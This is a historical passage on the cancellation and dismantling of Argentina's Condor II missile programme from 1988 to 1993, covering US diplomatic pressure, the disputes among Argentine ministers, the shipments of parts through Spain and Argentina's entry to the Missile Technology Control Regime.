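American officials had not always used that influence. Busso found no US policy aimed specifically at ending the missile before 1988. Ambassador Theodore Gildred had raised the missile with Horacio Jaunarena, then Alfonsín's defence secretary, in 1986. In September 1988, while Argentina was negotiating over its debts, the British press reported that the Reagan administration seemed reluctant to press the issue. The US defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, raised it with Jaunarena again that November. Jaunarena replied that Argentina would sign a multilateral agreement not to transfer such technology but would not renounce it unilaterally.

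Pressure against the Condor II had one early success. In August 1988 the Air Force prepared to launch the missile in public from a site in Patagonia and invited both Alfonsín and Gildred. The launch never took place because American officials objected, as did Argentina's foreign minister, Dante Caputo, who was worried about relations with Britain.

Under President George H. W. Bush, American officials used a strategy called issue linkage, making military cooperation, access to technology and support for Argentina's economic policy conditional on the end of the Condor. They took this message separately to each Argentine institution with something to lose, so that each would see how it would be affected.

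Bush raised the US objection to the Condor with Menem in Washington in September 1989. On the same trip, a Pentagon official, Nancy Doran, told Juliá that Argentina would get no credits or assistance unless the programme ended. Two months later, the US Congress lifted its 1977 ban on arms sales to Argentina, which gave the Argentine Air Force hope of buying American weapons. In March 1990, the head of the US Air Force, General Larry Welch, made ending the Condor a condition for discussing anything else with Juliá.

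The United States also tied cooperation on civil space to the missile. On 12 September 1990 American diplomats met Commodore Miguel Guerrero, who led the National Space Research Commission (CNIE). The commission was nominally civilian, but serving officers had run it since 1973. Guerrero spoke about a satellite the commission planned to build with NASA. Paul Maxwell, the US embassy's science counsellor, said there would be no joint satellite until Argentina had cleared up the question of the missile. He also asked for American technicians to be allowed to visit Falda del Carmen.

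Iraq had invaded Kuwait the month before. Until then, American officials had worried about the spread of missiles in general, but now they faced a war with Iraq, one of the Condor's customers. According to the Argentine journalist Martín Granovsky, the State Department ordered its ambassador, Terence Todman, to press harder.

### A missile that kept dying

Menem at first supported the missile. During his election campaign in April 1989, he called the project peaceful and said it should continue. He came from La Rioja, the province where the Air Force had its Chamical rocket range, and three days before he took office the officers there invited him to watch the launch of a short-range Alacrán missile. He also wrote that the MTCR was part of a system that a closed club of space powers used to protect its privileges. A foreign ministry official told Busso that this was the government's "mystical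 period" and that even Domingo Cavallo, Menem's first foreign minister, had been enthusiastic at the start.

Cavallo later gave a more personal explanation of Menem's change of mind. In a 1997 book attacking corruption in Menem's government, he wrote that Muammar Gaddafi told Menem in September 1989 that Libya had backed his campaign in return for talks on buying the Condor. According to Cavallo, Menem objected that the missile had no guidance system, and Gaddafi replied that it was enough for the Americans to fear it. Cavallo wrote that this made Menem more determined to end the project. If so, Menem concealed it, because that same month he told reporters in Washington that he would continue the project. Cavallo's account offers a possible reason for Menem to end the project, but it comes from a former minister who was criticizing Menem's government.

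Over the next two years the government ended the project again and again:

| Date | Step | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| October 1989 | Menem reportedly orders the Air Force to drop the project | US military intelligence sees signs of work in November and December |
| 21 April 1990 | Defence minister Humberto Romero announces a freeze, citing politics and lack of funds | The factory, the motors and the contracts |
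| 20 July 1990 | Secret Decree 1373 dissolves INTESA and cancels its contracts | The Air Force and its space commission hold everything |
| September 1990 | Menem secretly orders the Air Force to stop developing the missile | All the hardware |
| 28 May 1991 | Decree 995/91 cancels the project and creates CONAE | A choice between converting and destroying the hardware |

American officials doubted Argentina's assurances that the project was over. When Juliá told Reginald Bartholomew of the State Department in May 1990 that it had died, Bartholomew replied that it "has died many times, but still it continues dying". On 1 October Menem assured Bush that Argentina had "completely deactivated" the programme. In January 1991, on Menem's orders, about a dozen American officials toured Falda del Carmen and other sites. Cavallo had instructed the foreign ministry to show them everything, but the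 Air Force planned the visit its own way, and the Americans left unconvinced.

In February 1991 Argentina's new foreign minister, Guido Di Tella, reportedly told officials in Washington that he did not know what the Air Force was doing with the missile and could not guarantee that it had destroyed any parts. Busso says American pressure increased after this. Todman then wrote to the defence minister, Antonio Erman González, asking for something more concrete than an announcement.

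### The ministers' quarrel

Todman's letter set off a dispute that lasted from 16 April to 28 May 1991. By then Cavallo had moved to the economy ministry. He had concluded that Argentina could not have good relations with the United States or get World Bank help with its debt unless it gave up the Condor. He had just launched a plan to stop inflation by fixing the currency to the dollar, and the plan needed a new agreement with the country's creditors. He wanted to ship the assembled prototypes and the motors to the United States so that foreigners could verify the end of the project and Argentina could gain something from it.

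Di Tella sided with Cavallo. He pointed to an American law that restricted credit to countries developing unconventional weapons. He also argued on security grounds that Argentina was safer without missiles or nuclear weapons, because having them would start a regional arms race and attract foreign pressure.

According to Busso, González delayed the decision for as long as he could, but on 18 April he and the other ministers all accepted that the project must end. He is sometimes described as defending the missile, but the ministers then disagreed only about what to do with the hardware. González wanted to convert it to civil use, arguing that the factory belonged to the nation and that foreign partners might sue if Argentina destroyed it while contracts were still in force.

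Juliá and his officers objected to destroying anything. They had already claimed that doing so would be treason under the military code, but the justice minister had rejected this in a written opinion in October 1990. They now demanded a written order, so that nobody could hold them responsible for the loss of state property.

On 4 May Di Tella offered a compromise under which Argentina would destroy only the parts that had no civil use, seek an alternative space project with the United States, and move the space commission from the Air Force to the presidency. González did not refuse outright, and Di Tella took this as agreement. He had his ministry announce that the ministers were unanimous, but González's ministry then announced that they had decided nothing. On 6 May, while the defence ministry still insisted that the matter was open, Menem told an audience in Buenos Aires that the missile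 was "totally deactivated" and that no foreign government had put pressure on him.

González announced the end of the project on television on 9 May. The next day Ernesto Crespo, Juliá's predecessor, said that Argentina would become a "banana republic" if it gave up the missile. Menem ordered Juliá to punish him, and on 14 May Juliá gave Crespo 30 days of house arrest. Crespo was the only officer who had rebuked the president in public. The sentence was light, but Juliá carried out the order even though he opposed the policy himself.

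*Critical Mass*, a 1994 book by the journalists William Burrows and Robert Windrem, reports that Argentine generals stopped American observers from inspecting Falda del Carmen in May 1991, although Menem had approved the visit. NTI's chronology cites the book, but no other source confirms the account. Busso notes that journalists gave conflicting dates for the January tour, so the account may be a distorted version of that visit. The Air Force certainly resisted the policy, though, and the following year officers hid parts of the missile from their own government.

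### Decree 995/91

Menem signed the decree on 28 May 1991, together with González, Di Tella and Cavallo, and the government published it in the official gazette on 3 June. A second entry in NTI's chronology dates the decree to 28 August, citing a 1997 conference paper by Conrado Varotto, by then the head of CONAE. That date cannot be right, because the decree created CONAE, and by 23 August the new agency was taking over the old commission's offices and its president was already talking to the press. The mistake is easy to explain, because Argentina formally applied to join the MTCR on 28 August.

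The decree abolished CNIE and replaced it with CONAE, under the "direct and exclusive" authority of the president. The foreign minister was to chair CONAE's eleven-member board. The Air Force thus lost its control of space policy as well as its missile.

The decree also reserved Argentina's right to develop technology and science "for peaceful ends", while rejecting any offensive military use of space. The reservation made no exception for rockets, so a later government could read it as permission to build a satellite launcher. But the decree was domestic and unilateral, so it did not bind the United States or any other MTCR member to accept that reading. Article 4 required a national system of export controls on sensitive technology, which Argentina would need to join the regime.

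Article 7 gave the defence ministry 30 days to make a complete inventory of the commission's headquarters, the factory at Falda del Carmen and a research laboratory at San Miguel, all of which were to go to CONAE. The new agency also took over the commission's contracts with Consen and several related firms, as far as they were compatible with its purposes. González's fear of lawsuits was probably one reason for that clause.

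Article 8 covered every part of the Condor II, "in all of its versions and stages of development", and its stated aim was the "complete and irreversible cancellation" of the project. It was less definite about the means. In the Spanish text that Busso quotes, the government was to dismantle the parts, convert them and/or make them unusable (*desmantelar, reconvertir y/o inutilizar*), depending on whether they had a peaceful use. NTI's English version has "unused" for *inutilizar*, which is much weaker and seems to be a mistranslation, since unused parts could still be used later.

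Article 8 cancelled the project for good but did not mention destruction and left the fate of each machine open, much as Di Tella had proposed on 4 May. It also transferred the scientists, installations and materials to an agency set up to develop space technology. González could therefore tell the officers that Argentina was keeping its investment, and Cavallo could tell Washington that the missile had been cancelled. In August CONAE's first president, the astronomer Jorge Sahade, said that nobody had talked about destroying anything, but American officials had been asking for the factory to be destroyed since at least 17 May.

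### Peripheral realism

The best-known justification for the decision came from Carlos Escudé, a political scientist who advised Menem's foreign ministry. *Hacia una política espacial en la Argentina* (Blinder, 2015) sets out the main rules of his doctrine, peripheral realism, for poor, vulnerable states that matter little to the great powers' vital interests. Such a state should avoid political confrontation with the great powers unless its material interests, meaning its people's welfare and the basis of its own power, are at stake. Where its aims conflict with those of the dominant power in its region, it should keep a low profile and adapt, unless adapting causes tangible material losses.

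A government following this doctrine has to consider the harm a provocation may do it later as well as now. A great power may overlook a provocation today and hold it against the weaker state years later, when that state needs a loan. Escudé also redefined autonomy, which most Argentine governments had treated as freedom of action. He argued that even a weak state is free to defy a strong one, and that what matters is how much it loses by doing so. By this reasoning, a country that gives up a useless quarrel does not lose autonomy, because it saves its strength for quarrels that affect its people's lives.

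The Condor's cancellation fits the doctrine closely. The missile had no working guidance system, customers or funding, so Argentina seemed to lose little by giving it up, while keeping it put the country's credit at risk. Escudé listed the cancellation among the successes of the new foreign policy, along with restoring relations with Britain, supporting the American-led coalition in the Gulf and opening nuclear plants to Brazilian inspectors. But his book appeared in 1992, after the decision. Cavallo, a minister who needed a debt agreement, was already making the same calculation, and there is no evidence that he took it from a theory.

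The doctrine is more useful for explaining how Argentina negotiated. Busso describes two groups in the foreign ministry in 1992. One wanted to agree on a reward before Argentina destroyed anything. The other argued that the country was so widely distrusted that it had to dismantle the missile and prove itself reliable before negotiating benefits. The second group prevailed. Argentina therefore gave up its main source of leverage before agreeing on what it would receive in return, which is sensible only if the stronger party can be relied on to reciprocate.

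### The case against cancelling

Alfonsín called the cancellation a "useless, anti-Argentine, and unnecessary gesture" in October 1997, when Brazil was about to launch its own satellite rocket. Andrés Cisneros, the deputy foreign minister, replied that Alfonsín had continued a secret military project without controls or safeguards, while Brazil had its launcher because it had done things properly. Alfonsín was defending his own record, since he had signed the secret decrees. But his comparison with Brazil was fair, and Cisneros did not explain in his reply why Argentina could not have kept its factory and put it under proper controls.

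Alfonsín's party, the Radical Civic Union, had proposed this. Its officials told Busso they had supported the Condor because the state had already invested heavily in it, the technology had civil uses, and the missile could serve as a deterrent and bargaining chip over the Falklands when Argentina could not replace the weapons it had lost. In March 1993 Radical deputies accepted that the missile programme was over and supported joining the MTCR. They objected only to destroying the solid-fuel plant as a condition of entry, and suggested that international inspectors could ensure it served no military purpose.

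Chow's objection to safeguards was that inspectors cannot control what engineers learn. That objection was weaker here, because Argentina's engineers could already make large motors. But the regime had no inspectors to send, and few foreign governments would have relied on the word of Argentine officers who had just spent years misleading their own ministers about the plant.

Blinder places Argentina in the "semi-periphery", among countries with some industry and science but little power, and argues that the leading states restrict sensitive technology partly to protect their own markets. On this view, non-proliferation is also a trade policy, and the demands continue even after a country complies. He cites leaked American diplomatic cables from 2006 to 2009, in which US officials still objected to an Argentine satellite launcher although they had no evidence of any danger and believed that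 Argentina had kept its promises. He asks why, if Argentina gave up the missile to win trust, that trust did not extend to a civilian rocket.

The cables are good evidence that trust had limits, but weaker evidence of a commercial motive. The officials' stated reason was that a launcher is nearly the same machine as a missile, which is true and would have led them to object even without such a motive. Blinder concedes that Argentina probably could not have built its later satellites, several of them with NASA, while still pursuing the Condor. In *El proyecto del misil Cóndor II y la política espacial argentina* (2022), he concludes that Menem's foreign policy made the country politically trustworthy but economically more dependent, because the government combined it with free-market policies that neglected domestic technology. This is at least as much an argument against Menem's economics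 as against cancelling the missile.

Diego Hurtado, the historian of science who wrote the book's prologue, goes further, arguing that Argentina's present launcher project is less technologically complex than what the country had achieved three decades earlier. This is hard to accept for the missile as a whole, which never had working guidance, but more plausible for the solid-fuel motors. The critics have good reason to regret the loss of the factory, which worked, but much less reason to regret the loss of the missile.

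### Weighing the causes

American officials mostly credited their own efforts. Robert Walpole, who had followed the Condor at the State Department, told the Senate in 1999 that US efforts and the MTCR "worked extremely well and put a stop to the program". Michael Hardin, the former CIA analyst, called the cancellation the most successful case of missile non-proliferation. Busso also ranks outside pressure first, ahead of domestic politics and the personalities involved. Her ranking deserves more weight because she had no part in the policy, although many of her sources were officials in the foreign ministry, whose minister had sided with the United States.

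These judgements treat two separate events as one. The first is the standstill of 1988 and 1989. The regime's share in causing it is impossible to measure, because the project's problems made one another worse. The engineers could not make the guidance system work, and export controls made it harder to buy help. Consen fell behind, so Egypt threatened to stop paying, and Consen could not survive without its customers' money. American pressure and the Helmy case gave Egypt another reason to leave, while Iraq had spent its money on a war. A 1990 CIA assessment named international pressure, the MTCR and technical difficulties as causes, without estimating how much each contributed.

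Lack of money does not explain the second event, the renunciation of 1991. Argentina was already bankrupt in September 1989, when Menem said he would continue the project. A poor country can stop spending on a missile without cancelling it by decree, inviting foreigners to check or giving up the factory. Argentina took every step beyond a freeze after American demands, and the minister who pushed hardest for those steps needed American help with the debt. The economic crisis mattered because it made Argentina much more vulnerable to the threat of losing credit.

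Alfonsín's government kept the missile despite American complaints, but the complaints were milder then, and Egypt and Iraq were still paying for most of the project. By 1991 Argentina had a new president, the Cold War was over, and Iraq had become an enemy of the United States. Argentina had also restored relations with Britain and begun to cooperate with Brazil on space, so the missile had lost much of its military purpose. Because so much changed at once, it is impossible to tell from Argentina's case alone which of these changes was necessary for the cancellation.

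Civilian control of the military was another important difference. Alfonsín faced three army mutinies, and the Air Force stood by him; in January 1988 its planes flew over the rebels' positions. NTI's chronology suggests that he may have supported the Condor in return for this loyalty. Menem crushed the last mutiny in less than a day in December 1990, five months before he signed the decree. He could then risk offending the Air Force, whose officers obstructed him but did not rebel. This helps explain how he was able to cancel the missile, though not why he wanted to.

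MTCR membership seems to have been a weak incentive for cancelling the missile. In the accounts of the ministers' quarrel, Cavallo and Di Tella based their arguments on debt, credit and security, and neither claimed that membership would bring Argentina technology. When González met Todman on 17 May, he refused to destroy the factory. He hoped to keep it by promising, as a concession to the United States, that Argentina would adhere to the regime's rules.

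## Taking the programme apart, 1991 to 1993

Decree 995/91 gave the defence ministry 30 days to list everything at the Condor's main sites. More than seven months later, the ministry still had no list. Argentina shipped the missile abroad in two consignments, in January and September 1993, because Air Force officers held back the most sensitive parts the first time. When the second consignment left, Argentina was still arguing with the United States about three machines in the factory.

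### The inventory

The deadline was about the end of June 1991. According to NTI's chronology, the head of the Air Force, Brigadier José Juliá, ordered his men to abandon Falda del Carmen on 7 July. But the Air Force kept obstructing the inventory. In late August Pentagon officials said that Argentina was still developing the missile. They were probably wrong, since the money and the foreign partners were gone, but the government had no inventory to show them.

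CONAE, which was to receive all this property, completed an investigation of the project at the end of December. The foreign minister, Guido Di Tella, reported to President Menem that the Air Force was unwilling to dismantle the missile. The journalists Eduardo Barcelona and Julio Villalonga wrote that CONAE's officials had not travelled to see the factory. Both accounts can be true if the agency worked from documents, most of which the Air Force had written.

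On 7 February 1992 the defence minister, Antonio Erman González, said that his ministry would make an inventory before transferring the project to CONAE on 11 February. He denied that American inspectors were about to supervise the dismantling, and said there were no plans to destroy the missile. He handed over Falda del Carmen as planned, in a secret ceremony. Four days was very little time to list the contents of about 45 buildings. Busso found that senior officers kept hiding parts throughout 1992 to prevent the government, especially the foreign ministry, from getting a complete inventory.

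The transfer made CONAE legally responsible for things that officers still physically held. Juliá made use of this in March 1993, when the US ambassador, Terence Todman, asked him about missing parts. He answered that the Condor was now entirely CONAE's business.

The defence and foreign ministries disagreed even on whether whole missiles existed. In June 1992 an Argentine magazine previewed Barcelona and Villalonga's book, which alleged that the Air Force had two nearly complete Condor IIs in a secret arsenal, ready for launch. The defence ministry denied this, but the foreign ministry confirmed that there were two missiles, which NTI's English summary describes as "still armed". The Spanish word was probably *armados*, which also means "assembled". That meaning would fit the prototypes better, because the Condor II had no working guidance.

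### Why the cargo went through Spain

The government considered sending the parts directly to the United States, as Economy Minister Domingo Cavallo had wanted. It chose Spain, another MTCR member, because it thought this would anger the Air Force and the public less. Talks with Spain began in April 1992.

Spain also had a use for the technology, so Argentina's disposal of its missile could have helped another country build a satellite launcher. Spain's National Institute of Aerospace Technology (INTA) was developing a small one called Capricornio, and Spanish technicians visited Falda del Carmen that September. *Missile Developments* (1994), a digest of press reports in the *Nonproliferation Review*, records that they toured the workshops and discussed fuel, metallurgy, composite materials and guidance. They were interested in the Condor's solid propellant and in its steerable nozzle, which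 turns the exhaust to change the rocket's direction.

This suited González, who could tell the officers that Spain would recycle their work, but it suited Washington much less. At a meeting in Buenos Aires in mid-December, Todman was so suspicious of the Spanish that Di Tella had to vouch for their honesty, according to a report in the Madrid newspaper *ABC* translated by JPRS (1993), a US government service. It was reasonable to worry about an intermediary that wanted to use the cargo, though the newspaper thought Todman's mistrust excessive.

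The motors also posed a practical problem. In August 1992 the first stages of 14 missiles were in storage at Falda del Carmen, and officials were reluctant to blow them up there because the million inhabitants of nearby Córdoba, a stronghold of the opposition Radicals, would have heard the explosions. An engineer later recalled that each motor held 3.8 tonnes of propellant, so if all 14 were full, they held about 53 tonnes.

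American pressure continued while the two governments negotiated. The US defence secretary, Richard Cheney, raised the issue of the missile in Buenos Aires in February 1992, and in October Todman asked Di Tella to speed up the dismantling. In November President Bush wrote to Menem that he was confident of a prompt solution. Busso credits that letter with hastening the decision to ship the parts.

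### What the two shipments contained

A brigadier commanded the secret convoy that took the first load from Córdoba to the Puerto Belgrano naval base. It travelled very slowly because jolting and rubbing in the lorries might have overheated the sealant in the motors. The navy transport *Bahía San Blas* left for Spain on about 10 January 1993 and reached the naval base at Rota on the 29th. Argentina paid for the operation.

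Reports agree that the ship carried 14 motors, the same number that the *New York Times* had reported in storage the previous August, but they disagree about the airframes. *ABC* counted 30 before the ship sailed, while press reports of its arrival listed 17, along with two scale models. Nobody has explained the difference. The lower figure seems more reliable because it comes from a more detailed list, and because the figure of 30 was already circulating in May 1991, when the defence ministry denied a report that Argentina had, or could easily assemble, up to 30 missiles. *ABC* may have repeated an old estimate or counted separate sections of the same airframes.

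Sources also differ on the number of containers. Busso writes that the two shipments together filled 41. NTI's chronology lists all 41 under January but cites a later book by Busso, so it probably combines her total with the date of the first shipment.

Press reports in early 1993 said that the parts would go from Rota to an unnamed American port and that the United States would destroy them. According to the Buenos Aires newspaper *La Prensa*, in a translation by JPRS (1993), Todman told Juliá on 1 March that everything Washington had requested so far, except for one item, was already in the United States. Three days later González said that he could not confirm this, and that the parts had gone to Spain so that experts could study their peaceful uses.

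Todman was in a better position to know, and González had promised the Air Force that the parts would be recycled, so it is fairly certain that the first cargo reached the United States. The evidence that it was destroyed there is weaker, because it consists of statements about what the Americans intended to do.

The January shipment contained only the components the Air Force had chosen to surrender, which Busso calls the less important ones. Washington responded with an exact list of what was missing, including guidance equipment and nozzles. Officers had put the missing items on a ranch near Falda del Carmen. In 1990, according to a CIA report summarised by FAS, Menem had forbidden anyone to move missile production equipment around the country, so the government had long worried about this kind of concealment.

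In February 1993 Todman asked Argentine officials for the Condor's guidance computers and their software in a "non-paper", an unsigned note without official standing. Two versions of the note soon circulated. An Air Force source told *La Prensa* that the foreign ministry had cut two paragraphs, including one in which the Americans thanked Argentina for what it had already dismantled. Di Tella's officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the United States, while González's wanted to limit the concessions and protect the Air Force's reputation.

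The officers gave up the missing parts only when they could no longer resist the pressure. The second shipment left in mid-September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (26 September). Busso dates it to 27 September, which may be when it reached Spain. NTI also has an entry for 2 September, but it cites a headline saying that the parts would be sent in October. The next instalment of *Missile Developments* (1994) reports that these parts also went on to the United States.

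| Item | Position at the end of September 1993 |
|---|---|
| Motors | 14 shipped in January |
| Airframes | 17 or 30 shipped in January |
| Scale models | 2 shipped in January |
| Electronic guidance systems | 2 shipped in September |
| Computers | 3 shipped in September |
| Launch equipment | Launching devices and a tower shipped in September |
| Nozzles | Missing in January; Busso includes them among the parts later surrendered |
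| Propellant mixer, grinder and X-ray machine | Still at Falda del Carmen |
| Drawings and software | Some still owed to the United States |

### The mixer, the grinder and the X-ray machine

The new defence minister, Oscar Camilión, said in September that the dismantling was "all finished". American officials disagreed, because three machines at Falda del Carmen were on their list of items Argentina was to give up.

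The machines were used at successive stages of making a solid-fuel motor. The grinder reduced the solid ingredients to powder, whose fineness helps determine how fast the propellant burns. The mixer blended the powder with a rubbery binder into a propellant paste. The X-ray machine could reveal cracks and bubbles inside the finished motor. These expose more propellant to the flame, which raises the pressure and can burst the casing.

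Individually, such machines are the sort of equipment found in Category II, but together they were the core of a Category I factory. Washington was concerned with what Argentina could still make. At their March meeting, Todman and Juliá discussed how Falda del Carmen might be destroyed, because enough of it remained to restart the project.

The Radicals wanted Argentina to keep the plant under international safeguards, and Camilión partly accommodated them. In June 1993 he reportedly told a closed session of the Chamber of Deputies' defence committee that the government would not destroy Falda del Carmen but would find other work there for its civilian and military staff. By September he was proposing to mothball the three machines until experts had decided whether the factory could be converted.

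Argentina's case for keeping the equipment for civil use was strongest for the X-ray machine, since industry uses these machines to inspect castings, welds and aircraft parts. It was weaker for the mixer and the grinder. Few besides rocket makers need a mixer that can prepare propellant for a motor of nearly four tonnes, so "civil use" in practice meant a launcher or a large sounding rocket. Mothballing would also have preserved the machines for a later government that wanted missiles.

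It is unclear how the dispute ended, because neither Busso nor NTI's chronology records what became of the three machines after September 1993. The United States had offered to sponsor Argentina for membership if it surrendered all the sensitive material, and Argentina was a member by the end of November. A foreign official monitoring the disposal told the Los Angeles Times that he expected Argentina to satisfy the requirements. Argentina therefore most likely gave up the machines or disabled them that autumn, but Washington may have settled for a promise to leave them idle.

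Later events do not decide the question. NTI's survey of missile sites records only that Falda del Carmen switched to non-missile work. The first rockets of Argentina's later launcher programme burned liquid fuel, as expected if the mixer had gone. But the programme's officials were also anxious to avoid comparisons with the Condor, which was another reason not to use large solid motors.

### How other governments judged whether it was complete

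The regime had no inspectors, so the United States did most of the checking. In November 1992 Bush sent missile experts to Falda del Carmen to confirm that Argentina meant to dismantle the programme. They could examine what was at the factory, but the guidance equipment was probably already on the ranch. Spanish experts were present when workers loaded the first cargo, and Busso writes that the US embassy monitored the whole operation.

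Argentina also invited the regime's members to examine the crates' contents. The invitation probably applied to the September cargo, sent after the government had learned what its officers had left out of the first one. Busso mentions the invitation together with Decree 1903/93, which authorised the export. Argentina restarts its decree numbering each year, so number 1903 must have been issued after the first ship sailed in early January. Busso does not say whether any member accepted.

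The most effective check was the American list of missing parts. Busso does not explain how Washington compiled it. Intelligence must have helped, and suppliers' records probably did too, since much of the equipment came from firms in countries that belonged to the regime. Those records would show a sale even if Argentina had hidden the equipment. One of Busso's sources in the foreign ministry said that the factory had imported computers, an inertial guidance system and control cabins between 1987 and 1990.

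The item Todman still wanted in March 1993 was an "intelligent warhead". Juliá said that the Condor II had never had a computerised guidance system during his command, and González said that Argentina had never achieved a "smart" warhead. Six months later the government handed over two guidance systems and three computers. Argentina had bought the equipment but never made it work as a system, so both men could deny having the finished product while their officers kept the components. Todman may have meant those components, in which case he eventually got what he was asking for. There is no good evidence that a separate warhead of this kind existed.

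In August 1992 American officials also could not account for an unstated number of guidance systems, fewer than 14, that French firms had supplied. They wondered whether the systems had gone to Iraq or whether the Argentine Air Force was hiding them. The two that turned up in September 1993 showed that the Air Force had hidden at least some of them, but there may have been others. In April 1993 the news agency UPI reported that the Condor's guidance system had been at INTA in Spain since 1991. If the report was right, either this was a different set from the ones Argentina surrendered later or Spain had sent it back.

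No one could account for all the motors either. Camilión acknowledged that Argentina had exported 14 to Egypt, though an earlier count was 12, and said he did not know whether they had stayed there. UN inspectors could trace the two motors in Iraq only because the Security Council had given them search powers that nobody had in Argentina. To be sure that no motor was missing, an inspector would have needed the production records and evidence of what had happened to each motor, including those fired in tests. Camilión promised in September 1993 to publish the project's archives. Two weeks later, the Americans were still waiting for some of the drawings and software.

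Washington judged whether the surrender was complete by checking for the parts it already knew about. This was a demanding test, because Washington knew a great deal, but it could not detect a part that was on nobody's list. The timing of Argentina's entry to the regime also discouraged concealment. Members had invited Argentina to join in March, six months before the officers gave up the guidance equipment, but the invitation took effect only at the next plenary, late in the year. Until then, Argentina risked its membership if it concealed parts.

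### The engineers and the copies abroad

Drawings are easier to hide than motors, since anyone can copy them before surrendering the originals. Engineers' knowledge is even harder to remove. Decree 995/91 transferred the project's scientific staff to CONAE, and González said in February 1992 that the agency would hire technicians and researchers for "peaceful objectives". No public register shows how many moved, and records of individual careers are incomplete.

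Some Condor engineers turned to satellites. On 29 August 1996 a Russian rocket launched the µSAT-1, a small Argentine photographic satellite. Twenty engineers, most of whom had worked on the Condor, had built it at the aeronautics institute in Córdoba for $1.1 million. The project was close to what Chow had recommended for countries that gave up launchers, since it drew on the engineers' skills and relied on a purchased launch. But it was small, and the propellant and casing specialists needed at the Falda del Carmen factory would have had little to do on a satellite.

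Others went to the United States and later worked on rockets again. In July 2008, seventeen years after the decree, the Argentine newspaper *Perfil* reported that VENG, the company developing a satellite launcher for CONAE, and its partner institutions were employing engineers from the Condor. Researchers told the paper that some had come back from the United States specifically to join the project. CONAE insisted that it had started the launcher from scratch. That may be true of the design, but some of its engineers brought experience they had gained on the Condor in the 1980s.

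Argentina also had no control over what its partners had learned. Egyptian technicians had worked at Falda del Carmen, and Camilión said he could not rule out that Iraqis had been there too. The factory had twins in Iraq and Egypt. UN inspectors could deal with the one in Iraq, but Egypt had not lost a war and did not have to admit inspectors. In 2000 Steve Rodan reported in *Jane's Defence Weekly* that Israeli and American intelligence sources believed Egypt had passed Condor technology to North Korea. The following year he reported that Egypt was still working on a 900 km version of the missile. Both reports relied on unnamed intelligence sources, so they are weak evidence that Egypt did either. But if Egypt had kept its own drawings and trained staff, Argentina could not have prevented either by shipping its own material abroad.

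## Argentina's terms of entry and what it received

Argentina formally applied to join the MTCR in August 1991 and was admitted 27 months later. While the foreign ministry was seeking entry, the Air Force was still hiding parts of the Condor II. The terms were never published as a single list, and the members and the United States attached conditions as the talks went on. American agencies granted benefits in separate agreements, some long before the Air Force surrendered the missile.

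### From application to admission

Defence minister Antonio Erman González said on 5 May 1991 that Argentina was studying whether to join the Missile Technology Control Regime. When he announced the end of the Condor on 28 May, he said Argentina would follow the regime's guidelines. Any government can declare its "adherence" in this way, and each member decides for itself whether to recognise it. According to Ozga, Argentine officials then asked the members what regulations they would need, and the members informally offered to help.

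At the plenary in Washington in November 1991, Argentina asked the United States to report its adherence officially and to request an invitation to the next plenary, in Oslo. Félix Menicocci, a foreign ministry official, said that the news had caused "considerable satisfaction" among the members. In January 1992 he said that Argentina did not consider the regime discriminatory, although Menem had written in 1990 that it protected a closed club of space powers. Menicocci also wanted Argentina to join so that other countries would not use it again to develop their missiles.

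| Date | Step | Condition at issue | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 1991 | Argentina declares adherence | Public commitment to the guidelines | Each member for itself |
| 9 April 1992 | Menem issues Decree 603/92 | Effective export controls | An MTCR mission, then all members |
| 29 June to 2 July 1992 | Oslo plenary does not admit Argentina | Not published | All members |
| 8 to 11 March 1993 | Canberra plenary invites Argentina | Access to the missile factory | The United States, then all members |
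| September 1993 | Second shipment leaves | Surrender of the Condor's equipment | The United States, using its own list |
| 29 November to 3 December 1993 | Interlaken plenary admits Argentina | "Satisfactory elimination of missile components" | All members |

The mission visited Argentina in April 1992 and consisted of one official each from the United States, France, Japan and Norway. Members responded well to its report on Argentina's export controls at the Oslo plenary, but still did not admit the country. On 24 July the French embassy in Buenos Aires told the foreign ministry that the members approved of the decree and wanted to continue the dialogue. Argentina had therefore met the condition on export controls by mid-1992. Ozga gives no reason for the refusal, but the missile was probably the reason. Argentina had not yet surrendered any hardware, and three weeks before the plenary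 the foreign ministry had confirmed that two whole missiles existed.

Countries with nothing to dismantle got in faster. Switzerland applied in February 1992 and joined in May, and Ireland, which made no Category I items, joined at the Oslo meeting. Hungary is a closer comparison because it owned Scud missiles. It applied in December 1992 and was invited in Canberra less than three months later, on condition that it destroy the missiles. Argentina had waited 18 months for the same invitation. Owning missiles was perhaps less of an obstacle than the members' doubts about whether Argentina's government controlled the officers who held them.

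The United States backed Argentina's application in Canberra. Argentina had helped its case by agreeing to let Americans inspect the missile factory. The members made their invitation conditional on Argentina giving up the Condor's equipment. In practice, Washington would decide whether Argentina had met that condition, since it had the list of missing parts.

NTI's chronology lists a note from Argentina reaffirming its adherence under 4 to 7 November 1992, and an American invitation to the Interlaken meeting under 29 November 1992. The days in the first entry match the November 1991 plenary and the day in the second matches the November 1993 plenary, so the first entry is probably a year late and the second a year early.

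### Decree 603/92

Decree 603/92 required a government licence for exports of missile, nuclear and certain chemical goods, including technology and technical assistance. Menem issued it on his own authority, although Ozga describes it as legislation adopted by the national assembly. The IAEA's *Declaration of the Argentine Government on a Regime for Sensitive Exports* (1992) reproduces his announcement of 27 April.

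The decree adopted the MTCR's list of controlled goods. The government would generally refuse any export that might contribute to a missile or space launcher. Exporters also needed a licence for unlisted goods if they knew or suspected that the buyer would use them for weapons of mass destruction. The government said it would not normally let state employees work on such weapons abroad and would discourage private citizens from doing so.

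The United Nations' *Outline of the sensitive and military equipment control regime* (1995), a paper submitted by Argentina, explains how the licensing worked. The exporter applied to a secretariat in the defence ministry, which asked a technical body for its opinion. For missile technology, this body was CONAE, the civilian space agency. Officials from the ministries of defence, foreign affairs and economy then decided whether to allow the sale. If they agreed, they gave the exporter a permit to show to customs. More senior officials had to settle any disagreements, but none had reached them by May 1995.

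These three ministries had fought over the Condor, and each now had a say in every sensitive sale. The government also promised to report regularly to Congress, which had played no part in decisions about the missile. President Alfonsín had used a secret decree to approve the delivery of 44 Condor motors to Egypt. Such a sale would have been much harder under the new rules.

The decree regulated only exports. Jordan pointed out in *La Argentina y su normativa y mecanismo de Control de Exportaciones Sensitivas* (2014) that the rules do not limit research, development or manufacture inside Argentina. The country could therefore legally build a launcher while refusing to sell launcher parts abroad.

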